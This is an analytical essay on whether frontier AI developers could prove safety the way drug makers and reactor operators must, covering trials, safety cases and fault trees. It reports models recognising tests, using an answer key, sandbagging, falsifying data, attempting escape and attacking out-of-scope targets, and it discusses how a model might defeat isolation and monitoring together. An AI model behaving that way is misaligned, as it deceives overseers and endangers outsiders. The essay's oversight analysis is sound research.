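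A gap that small could easily be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting a beginner's chance of success by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but the work was much harder than they expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

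Other results were weak evidence of a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the low success rates, the researchers devised an analysis that combined all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

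Neither a developer required to prove its model safe nor a regulator required to prove it dangerous could do so with these results. But the trial did correct some expectations. AI models had already outperformed experts on written biology tests, and specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed for a companion study expected 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. In the trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

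The trial also measured a stand-in for the harm. Drug regulators often accept stand-ins, such as tumour size instead of survival time, when years of research connect them to the outcome that matters. But nobody has established how success in these tasks relates to the chance of an attack. The participants worked on separate tasks with the materials supplied, so even those who finished had not shown they could make a weapon. The trial estimated the average effect on beginners, while the danger may come from a few unusually capable people. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

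The treatment changed during the trial, even though eight weeks would be short for a drug trial. OpenAI released GPT-5 six weeks after the start, and participants got access to it. Eleven days later they also got Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.1. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, newer models had replaced all of these. Releases have not slowed since. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and had added two more GPT-6 models to its safety report by 22 September. An eight-week trial of Astra begun on its release date would have ended in late October, so newer models can overtake the one being tested before a trial of this length ends.

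Old results for a medicine stay useful because the molecule doesn't change. Hong's trial is a useful baseline for 2025, but it cannot set an upper limit on how much a more capable model would help.

### Models that recognise a test

A drug trial has to account for patients' expectations, but the drug's chemistry is the same inside and outside the trial. An AI model may itself behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested.

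*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models the records of 746 conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The models ranked a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than those companies' earlier ones. This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they notice tests unprompted or behave differently when they do.

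A test can mislead when the system being tested can detect it, as Volkswagen's diesel cars showed. Their software turned the pollution controls fully on when it detected the conditions of an official emissions test, and turned them down on the road. The laboratory measurements were accurate but useless as evidence about ordinary driving. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model could learn to behave similarly without anyone intending it, because training may reward good behaviour only in situations that look like tests.

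OpenAI and Apollo Research found evidence of such an effect in September 2025, when they trained models to stop taking covert actions. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Evaluation Differential* that the training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and decreased when they inserted such reasoning. At least part of the improvement therefore depended on the models recognising the test, and might disappear in ordinary use.

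Newer results are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers altered models' internal signals linked to recognising a test. Safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

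A model's answers are also a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. Heidari and colleagues could tell test questions from ordinary ones by the internal activity of each of their six models, yet at least 94 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognised a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic looked inside its own models and found signs of recognition in 26 per cent of the problems in a standard programming test, and in less than 1 per cent of real conversations.

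Vishwarupe and colleagues give an example of how a model's recognition that it is being tested could reverse a safety finding. Suppose a regulator allows a model to scheme against its users in no more than 10 per cent of cases, and the model does so in 5 per cent of test runs. If being tested lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25 per cent, and the model fails the standard it appeared to meet. Repeating the test would not reveal this, because even thousands of runs without a failure show only that failures are rare in tests.

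Apollo had this problem when it tested Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of another frontier model for the same reason.

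Tests of ability can also mislead if the model recognizes that it is being tested. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out which web-research test it was taking, found the answer key and used it. A model could also hide a dangerous ability by doing badly on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to, could do this without its monitors detecting it.

Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on the road. OpenAI tried something similar with Astra. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had previously given to AI models and had Astra do the next step of each in a simulated workspace. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times, or about once in 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of these sessions, compared with 0.76 per cent for the mixture of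 other models that had done the original work. Even after OpenAI excluded sessions in which Astra or Sol showed this awareness, Astra had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is better evidence than an artificial test, though it covers only the kind of work that OpenAI's employees do.

### Changes after approval

A drug company cannot alter an approved molecule and sell the new one under the old approval, but companies often change AI models after release. They can fine-tune a model, or train it further, often on a small set of examples, which may give it new abilities or weaken its safeguards. They can also connect it to tools or turn it into an agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself. Carpenter and Ezell say all of these changes can alter the risk.

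Even a change to a model's instructions can make it much safer or riskier. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces and counted unwanted outcomes such as unauthorized payments and leaks of private data. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome in 18.8 per cent of tests. When OpenAI gave the model a written policy on when to ask the user for permission, the rate fell to 8.0 per cent. If a regulator had approved the model on the lower figure, a business that dropped the policy would be running a much riskier product than the one approved. For Astra, another model, the policy reduced the rate only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent, so the regulator could not assume that the policy would work equally well for every model.

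A model's name isn't enough to identify what the regulator has approved either. OpenAI notes that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. On 29 September, 26 days after Astra's release, OpenAI extended its safety report to cover "dots", a new line of always-on agents that run on Astra.

An AI regulator could approve a model together with its instructions and tools, and require new tests after any significant change. The developer would have less time to collect evidence about each version. This approach could work when the developer runs the model on its own computers, but it would fail for open-weight models because nobody can recall the copies. Researchers are trying to build models that resist harmful fine-tuning, but Carpenter and Ezell consider it still an open question how far such methods can help.

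### Tests that harm outsiders

The people who take the first doses of a new drug have agreed to the risk, and usually only they can be hurt. Some AI tests, by contrast, endanger people who do not know a test is happening.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an independent testing organisation, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work afterwards.

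OpenAI also tightened its isolation of models under test, encrypted the model files and extended its monitoring, which alerts staff who can stop a run. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra in a full simulation. It gave the model difficult hacking problems in which internet access appeared to be on by accident, but all the websites and targets were fake. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. When the institute made it clearer that the internet was off limits, the number fell to 2 of 500.

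These figures are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own test of the same tendency. OpenAI planted forbidden targets near some very hard hacking problems. Astra attacked none of them, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack in 55 per cent of runs. OpenAI acknowledges that a result of zero does not show that Astra would respect every boundary. The British test found a failure that OpenAI's missed, which suggests a regulator should not rely on a single test designed by the developer.

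Testing in a simulation protects outsiders but weakens the evidence. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were fake, and it sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as fake, the British result is weak evidence of how it would treat real ones. But the institute points out that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before exceeding their instructions. A more realistic test can reveal more, but it can also make a mistake by the testers more dangerous.

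The FDA can block even the first human trial of a drug, so a comparable rule for AI would have to cover dangerous tests and use inside the company as well as public release.

### Whether approval would produce the missing evidence

Supporters of approval reply that the evidence is missing because nobody has required companies to produce it. The AI Now Institute made this argument in 2024 in *Lessons from the FDA for AI*. Drug companies learned to produce good evidence about their products because they could not sell a drug without it.

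Carpenter and Ezell's account of the FDA partly supports this. A company that needs approval does more testing than it otherwise would, because the regulator usually sets a higher standard than the company would. Testing methods also improved alongside the law. At first, under a 1906 law, officials could act against most bad medicines only after they went on sale.

Researchers had been running randomized trials of medicines since the 1940s, so when Congress required proof of effectiveness in 1962, it spread an existing method. AI developers have no equivalent method for estimating the chance of a catastrophe. If a regulator demanded such an estimate today, it would either get figures that nobody could check or keep every frontier model off the market until someone invented a better test.

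AI Now's argument is more persuasive when applied to misuse, because researchers can study how much a model helps people. A regulator could require a trial four times the size of Hong's, which the largest developers should be able to afford. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund Hong's trial. The regulator could also give outside testers months instead of days and make companies publish unfavourable results.

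More testing may not help much with loss of control if models behave differently when they recognise a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues also warn that once a test is public, developers may train their models to pass it without making them safer in ordinary use. They suggest regularly changing some details of the tests and keeping others secret. Drug regulators don't need to do this, because a molecule doesn't act differently depending on what a trial measures.

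Carpenter and Ezell expect regulators to learn gradually, as the FDA did, perhaps starting with lighter rules such as registration and incident reports. They acknowledge that learning gradually could fail badly if the most severe harm came first.

### Releasing a model in stages

The nearest counterpart to the phases of a drug trial is staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a small group, checks the results and then lets more people use it. OpenAI did a version of this with Astra. The model had to pass tests of whether it respected its limits before employees could use it. Its use inside the company was restricted at first and later widened, and public release followed. OpenAI made each of these decisions itself, whereas under approval regulation a government agency could have refused to allow the next stage.

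Staged release could produce better evidence about common problems than a drug trial does. A developer could randomly split a million users evenly between the new model and the old one, then compare complaints or unauthorized payments within days. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer could also withdraw it much faster than a drug company can recall tablets from pharmacies.

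But the first users may not resemble the later ones. Drug companies try to enrol patients like those who will eventually take the medicine, whereas a developer that releases a dangerous model to trusted organisations first deliberately leaves out the people most likely to misuse it. Similarly, OpenAI treats its simulation mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because outside users do different things.

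Small groups also reveal little about rare harms. Suppose 10,000 people use a model for a month without a serious incident. By the rule of three, the monthly rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 incidents a month among 100 million users. If even one incident would be a catastrophe, any stage of the release large enough to rule it out would be too large to be safe. The developer would instead have to explain what prevents the catastrophe, as a reactor designer does.

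## Whether an AI model can have a safety case like a reactor's

British nuclear operators use a safety case to explain what prevents a disaster. AI companies have borrowed the idea. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research programme in 2024. But a reactor's safety case depends on engineers who understand the design, and nobody yet understands a frontier model that well.

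### What an AI safety case would contain

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives state how safe the system has to be. The arguments explain why the system meets them, and the evidence supports the arguments. The scope sets out the conditions under which the case holds, such as who may use the model and which safeguards are running.

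They sketch an example safety case for an imaginary model with a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with a free account can use the model, while an AI assistant monitors for misuse and reports it to staff. The objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people below 1 in 10 million a year. The evidence includes test results, reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave, and a forecast of how far people could improve it after release. If the improvements exceed the forecast, the developer has to write a new case.

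Reviewers of a safety case assume the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. The case has to show that the system itself is safe, not only that the developer followed good practice. Most large developers already have a safety framework, a company policy that calls for more safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. A safety case would also have to explain why a model below that level is safe enough.

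Buhl and colleagues admit there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, even in older industries, where critics say such cases can create false confidence. They add that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more dangerous future models.

### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

In another 2024 paper, Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out four main arguments for a model's safety. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model can be trusted not to try. The developer can also rely on the advice of other AI systems, but would then have to show that those systems were trustworthy.

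The simplest argument is inability, which means that the model is not capable of the harm in question. Some research reactors produce so little heat that their fuel cannot melt, so nobody needs to prove that their emergency pumps are reliable. A developer can test whether a model knows enough to help with a biological weapon. But the tests have to bring out everything the model can do, and Hong's laboratory trial was too small to rule out a doubling of beginners' success. The argument also no longer holds once a model becomes capable enough to do the harm.

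The developer then needs safeguards, such as restricting who can use the model, isolating it from the internet and monitoring what it does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies heavily on isolation during training because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment, which means getting a model to act as people intend.

A trustworthy model would be more like a reactor whose physics slows the chain reaction as it heats up. Trustworthiness is the hardest argument to support, because the evidence has to cover the model's behaviour in situations it does not classify as tests. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before resigning, says current tests cannot guarantee safe behaviour after release, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*.

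### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York, a centre of research on safety cases, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In most of the AI literature, the developer finishes a model, tests it and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing seriously wrong. Safety engineers start the case when design begins and revise it until the system is retired.

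Aircraft makers test engines by firing birds at them, but Feakins and colleagues point out that people trust aircraft because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that a test flight without a crash would not be enough. Few AI safety cases discuss the equivalent decisions by AI developers, such as what data to train on and whether to adopt a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

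The York researchers also found gaps in the arguments themselves. In one published example, the claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rested directly on test results, with no explanation of why those results justified it. They worry about "paper safety", in which a company writes a document to confirm a decision it has already made.

Their remedy is ordinary risk management. The developer lists the events that could cause harm and removes the cause of each where possible. When it can't remove a cause, it makes the event less likely or less damaging, records the remaining risk and names someone responsible for accepting it. They illustrate this with a structured argument about deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction. For each danger, the developer has to show what it did during development, at release and afterwards.

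This would make it easier to see where a company could have chosen a safer design, but it would not measure the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues give an example of risk reduction in which OpenAI and Apollo cut a form of scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent, and suggest that the developer might accept the rest. But part of that improvement depended on the models recognising that they were being tested, so the remaining risk in ordinary use could be considerably higher.

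They also recommend the British rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. This rule is hard to apply to human extinction, which they concede would appear to be infinitely severe. On that assumption, no precaution would be too expensive, and the developer could never release anything. A regulator would need a separate upper limit on the risk, as British nuclear regulators have.

Another York researcher doubts that the established methods can be applied at all. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers start by drawing a boundary between the system and its surroundings, then list the conditions in which the system has to be safe. A lift has an obvious boundary and a narrow range of uses, but an AI agent may write new software, start other agents and take on tasks its developer never considered. Long thinks that drawing the boundary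 for such a system requires scientific answers that nobody has yet. Engineers also usually set aside deliberate misuse, which is one of the main concerns with AI agents.

### Why a model cannot be checked against a specification

A reactor designer can state how thick a pipe must be and what pressure it must withstand. An inspector can measure the pipe, and an engineer can calculate when it will burst. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell object that nobody can do the same for a model whose behaviour emerges from training. Its developers chose the data, the scoring and the general structure of the network, but training set the parameters. An inspector could read all trillion parameters without finding a rule about when to obey an instruction.

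Interpretability research tries to solve this by working out what a model's internal activity means. Researchers can find patterns of activity that correspond to particular ideas, then strengthen or suppress those patterns and see how the model's answers change. In 2025, Anthropic researchers who traced the steps inside one model reported a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Since then, interpretability has become a practical tool for finding faults. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let researchers from the company Goodfire examine its models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

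Methods that examine a model's internal workings are much better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. If researchers find internal signs of deception, the developer has good reason to stop. Finding none doesn't establish that the model is honest, because the researchers may not know what to look for. A regulator could not rely on a partial explanation of a model the way it relies on a stress calculation for a whole pipe.

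Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write down before they answer, but they may be losing this ability. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that one former OpenAI researcher had been investigating why the reasoning of Astra-class models was harder to monitor.

Formal verification would provide stronger evidence, because it proves mathematically that a program always meets a specification. In 2009 researchers completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. It had nearly 9,000 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 person-years. In 2017 other researchers proved properties of small neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons. The inputs were a few numbers, such as distance and speed, so the researchers could define correct advice exactly. Later tools can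 handle larger networks, but they mostly prove narrow claims, such as that small changes to an image will not alter how a network classifies it.

Nobody can write an equally exact definition of "does not help anyone make a weapon". Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose models, since engineers have long doubted that these methods are practical even for simpler software. When Anthropic sketched some safety cases in 2024, it also thought a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world was probably infeasible. It still wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

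Verifying the software that confines a model is more realistic, but a proof would cover only what the specification included. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI model in training reached the internet because the system that looks up web addresses was misconfigured. Error-free code with the same settings would also have allowed the model to connect.

### A fault tree for an escaped model

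A fault tree like the reactor's can also describe an AI harm, such as a catastrophe caused by a model that escapes from its isolated computers during training. This happens only if the model tries to escape, the isolation fails, nobody stops the model in time, and the escape leads to a catastrophe.

The figures below are invented.

| Step | Invented figure | Available evidence | Can anyone supply the real figure? |
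|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks in a year | 1 million | Company records | Yes |
| The model tries to get out | 1 in 1,000 tasks | Tests, with very different results | **Not yet** |
| The isolation fails | 1 in 1,000 attempts | Practice attacks and past escapes | **Not yet**, for a more capable model |
| Nobody stops the model in time | 1 in 100 escapes | Planted misbehaviour and practice shutdowns | **Not yet**, for concealed actions |
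| The escape causes a catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 unstopped escapes | Almost none | **No** |

If the steps are independent, the expected number of catastrophes a year is

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 100,000

That is 100 times the limit in Buhl's illustration. The arithmetic is the same as for the reactor's pumps, but the inputs are much worse.

According to Asianet Newsable, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 5.5 attempted to escape in 1.5 per cent of test runs. Such rates can depend on the conditions of the test. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, Astra attacked forbidden targets 30 times less often when its instructions were clearer. A pump's failure rate also depends on conditions, but engineers know which ones matter and can test the pump in them.

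The strength of the isolation is easier to measure. By the rule of three, 3,000 unsuccessful escape attempts would rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000, and a large developer could arrange that many. OpenAI continually tests its training system by having teams of its strongest models try to escape from it. However, the attempts have to be as varied and skilful as those of the model the system will hold. Developers train new models to be more capable than the old ones, so the models used in the tests may be weaker than the next model.

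OpenAI can also time its response to a problem. According to IT之家, it has built a "control room" that stops further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an order. But someone has to notice the problem before giving the order. Developers can test a monitor by planting examples of known kinds of misbehaviour, but these tests give little idea of how often it would miss a new kind, or one that the model hid.

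The final figure, the share of unstopped escapes that cause a catastrophe, is close to guesswork. Even 30 escapes without a catastrophe would not rule out a rate of 1 in 10, and letting that many happen in order to measure the rate would be too dangerous.

The tree also covers only one path. A thief could copy the model, or an employee could be tricked into helping it, and each path left out makes the total too low. But Lewis's review group found reactor fault trees useful for deciding which accidents mattered most, even though it distrusted the totals. An AI developer could use this tree the same way, for example to see that cutting off internet access during training helps whatever the model's intentions are.

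### When one model can act against several safeguards

The calculation above assumed that the isolation and the monitoring fail independently. If a tenth of the failures that let the model out also disable the monitoring, the chance that nobody stops the model once it is out rises from 1 per cent to about 11 per cent, and the risk of catastrophe rises to about 1 in 9,000 a year. If the model escapes only when it can get past both, the monitoring does not reduce the risk, which is then 1 in 1,000 a year.

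A flood may happen to disable two of a reactor's pumps at once, but a capable model might deliberately search for weaknesses in its safeguards. The skills that help it get through its isolation could also help it mislead a monitor. Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards assumes that they fail independently, so it becomes less safe as models become more capable.

AI models can also fail together for ordinary reasons. Copies of one model have the same faults, and in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the same attack on Hugging Face. Developers also use AI models to clean training data, attack their own security systems and monitor other models. If a model and its monitor had similar training, they may have the same blind spots.

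Robinson, the former OpenAI safety lead, wants AI companies to operate more like nuclear plants, with layers of redundancy so that one person's mistake cannot cause a catastrophe. OpenAI says it already uses defence in depth, with four layers of protection. Extra layers, like the reactor's pumps, help little if they share a weakness.

Some protections depend less on the model than others. Unplugging a network cable works the same way however clever the model is. OpenAI's control room operates in the computers that run the model, so it does not depend on each research project having its own off switch. Researchers in a field called AI control design safeguards on the assumption that the model is trying to defeat them. To test the safeguards without having to trust the model, they ask a team of people or other models to play the hostile model. The result depends on how well the team imitates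 a model that may be more skilful than they are.

These protections are strongest during training, when OpenAI can keep a model off the live internet. Once employees or customers use the model for real work, it needs access to the internet, company messages and code. OpenAI says alignment and controls on the wider system then become more important, but it also says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment. The safety case therefore depends more on alignment as the model becomes able to do more damage.

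### How small the risk would have to be

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of *When Code Isn't Law*, has suggested that the risk of human extinction from AI should be no more than 1 in 100 million a year. At that limit, with about 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would still be 80 a year.

By the rule of three, showing by observation alone that a system met this limit would take about 300 million trouble-free system-years. A million copies of a model would need 300 years to reach that total, and even that would not be enough, because the copies would share faults and so would not be independent. Any developer claiming to meet Russell's limit would therefore have to rely almost entirely on calculation, and the fault tree shows that there is little to base that calculation on.

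In 2024 Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer and colleagues based their "affirmative safety" proposal on such limits, which a regulator would set. Developers would have to supply evidence about the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and about the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. The proposal doesn't explain how to turn this evidence into a probability, so no developer today could defend the estimate that a strict limit would require.

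The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has never defined "adequate protection" numerically, so a law could likewise require AI developers to prove their models are safe without setting a numerical limit. But the NRC's staff do have a working limit for core damage, and a detailed calculation they can compare with it.

AI developers mostly publish risk ratings in words rather than numbers. Anthropic, for example, rated risk as "low" in a September 2026 system card. A reader cannot tell whether "low" means 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, or whether another company would mean the same by it. In its 2025 policy, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Anthropic promised an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to "acceptable levels". Wasil and Clymer's proposal uses similar language, but under Anthropic's policy the company would decide what was acceptable.

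OpenAI has since suggested setting limits on what models can do instead of on the risk they pose. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes each set level of capability. They would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For the first level, a company would mainly have to show that it could still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve.

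Capability is used as a substitute for the chance of a catastrophe because it is easier to measure. Reactor rules use similar substitutes, such as the maximum temperature of the tubes that hold the fuel. Engineers know what happens to the metal above 1,204°C, but nobody knows at what perplexity a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published.

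### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on 28 September 2026, eight days after its model reached the internet. OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

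The guidelines address part of the York critique because they apply while the developer is still building the model. But they don't cover internal use or public release. They cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. In November, OpenAI described safety cases as one of the processes it had introduced, and said a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public.

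A safety case has to address alignment, containment and monitoring. The developer should correct training tasks that reward cheating, track whether the model recognises tests, and set a level of recognition that would block further progress. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because a model scored on its reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing. The developer should keep records that nobody can alter and attack its own isolation system to find weaknesses. It also needs a monitor that catches known kinds of misbehaviour.

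The guidelines give no numerical limit on the remaining risk, so the decision depends on who reviews the case. The Chinese journalist 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A colleague of the people who wrote the case looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the training run.

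The written dissent is a good safeguard against paper safety, and a single-veto rule is stricter than a majority vote. But all the judges work for a company that wants the model finished. Auditors and the board's safety committee can examine the case, though OpenAI does not say they must approve it. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation can refuse to let an operator load fuel even if every executive at the company is satisfied.

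OpenAI brought in more outside scrutiny on 16 November, when it signed agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's description of their work as "complementing our safety cases". Over four months, six people from Apollo will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward the model for working against its developers.
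- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The model has not attempted it during use inside the company.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These are the kind of specific claims that a safety case needs. The assessors can see training data, unfinished versions of models and the monitoring system. Apollo will publish its methods and conclusions. OpenAI may remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the cuts affect its report. Outside readers would still have to trust Apollo about the removed evidence, though that is better than relying on OpenAI alone.

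A dispute that autumn raised doubts about how freely OpenAI's own staff can challenge a safety case, since written dissent is useful only if staff feel safe writing it. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its safety-case programme. Korbak and colleagues wrote to the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking clear rules on handling sensitive information, "not for raising safety concerns". The researchers dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

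Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement if the company carried them out in full. But in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he doubts that meeting all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is that the company's list of risks might be incomplete. He would also count any attempt by a model to misbehave as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. Reactor regulators already learn from near misses in this way.

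The guidelines do specify what should happen when a safeguard fails. If nobody answers an urgent alert in time, the training run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a flaw that undermines the safety case, the company should be ready to pause every run that depends on it. After a serious incident, it should investigate the cause, tell anyone outside the company who was affected, and publish its findings.

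OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes stop, as when it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than Astra about its actions and more likely to exceed its instructions. OpenAI still hoped to use the same underlying model for further training. But OpenAI's executives decide when a run may resume. When the NRC closed the Peach Bottom reactors in 1987, the owner had to wait two years for the agency's permission to restart.

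## The argument that AI developers must prove safety first

No developer can yet show, by trial or by calculation, that a frontier model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton argue that developers should bear the burden of proof, as drug companies and reactor owners do. Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, the technology behind current AI models, and has warned about the dangers of AI since he left Google in 2023.

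### What Russell and Hinton propose

Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, pointed out that governments already regulate nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches. He wrote that the provider in each case has to show that its product meets stated safety criteria before selling it, and added, "If that's not possible, so be it." In September 2026 he said that slowing AI development was not enough. According to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he wants "a barrier across the track", which a company may cross only after demonstrating that its system has the necessary safety properties.

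Hinton made a similar proposal on a podcast in October 2026, soon after attending a closed briefing for American senators. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reports that the idea of treating AI like a new drug came up there. Hinton said a drug company has to do about $1 billion worth of work to convince the FDA, and he called such a process "the very least we should have for AI" (quoted in Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*). In November he told The Guardian that companies should give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm, according to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*.

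Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Frontier AI may gravely harm people who never agreed to the risk.
2. The law makes the developers of medicines and reactors prove safety, even when proof is hard.
3. Difficulty of proof is no reason to excuse a developer from it.
4. Frontier AI resembles medicines and reactors in the respects that matter.
5. Therefore, nobody may build or release a frontier model without showing that it is safe enough.

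Hinton would apply the FDA's test, which weighs benefits against harms, while Russell wants fixed safety criteria, which is closer to reactor licensing. The difference matters because an AI model's benefits go mainly to its users and owners, but a catastrophe could kill people who never used it. Under Hinton's test, a large enough benefit to some people could justify a risk to everyone.

Hinton's proposal also covers only the release of AI systems, whereas Russell told NDTV that countries should ensure nobody can even build a system that escapes human control. A rule that covered only release would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

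Hinton does not want AI development to stop, according to Financial Express. But if no developer can produce the statistical evidence he asks for, his approval system would stop new releases. He would then have to accept that result or settle for weaker evidence.

### How likely the harm is

Patients agree to take a drug, but people who live downwind of a reactor usually haven't agreed to its risks, and most of the people an AI catastrophe would affect haven't agreed to that risk either. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports that Russell accuses technology executives of playing "Russian roulette". Players of that game usually risk only their own lives, whereas the executives would be risking other people's too.

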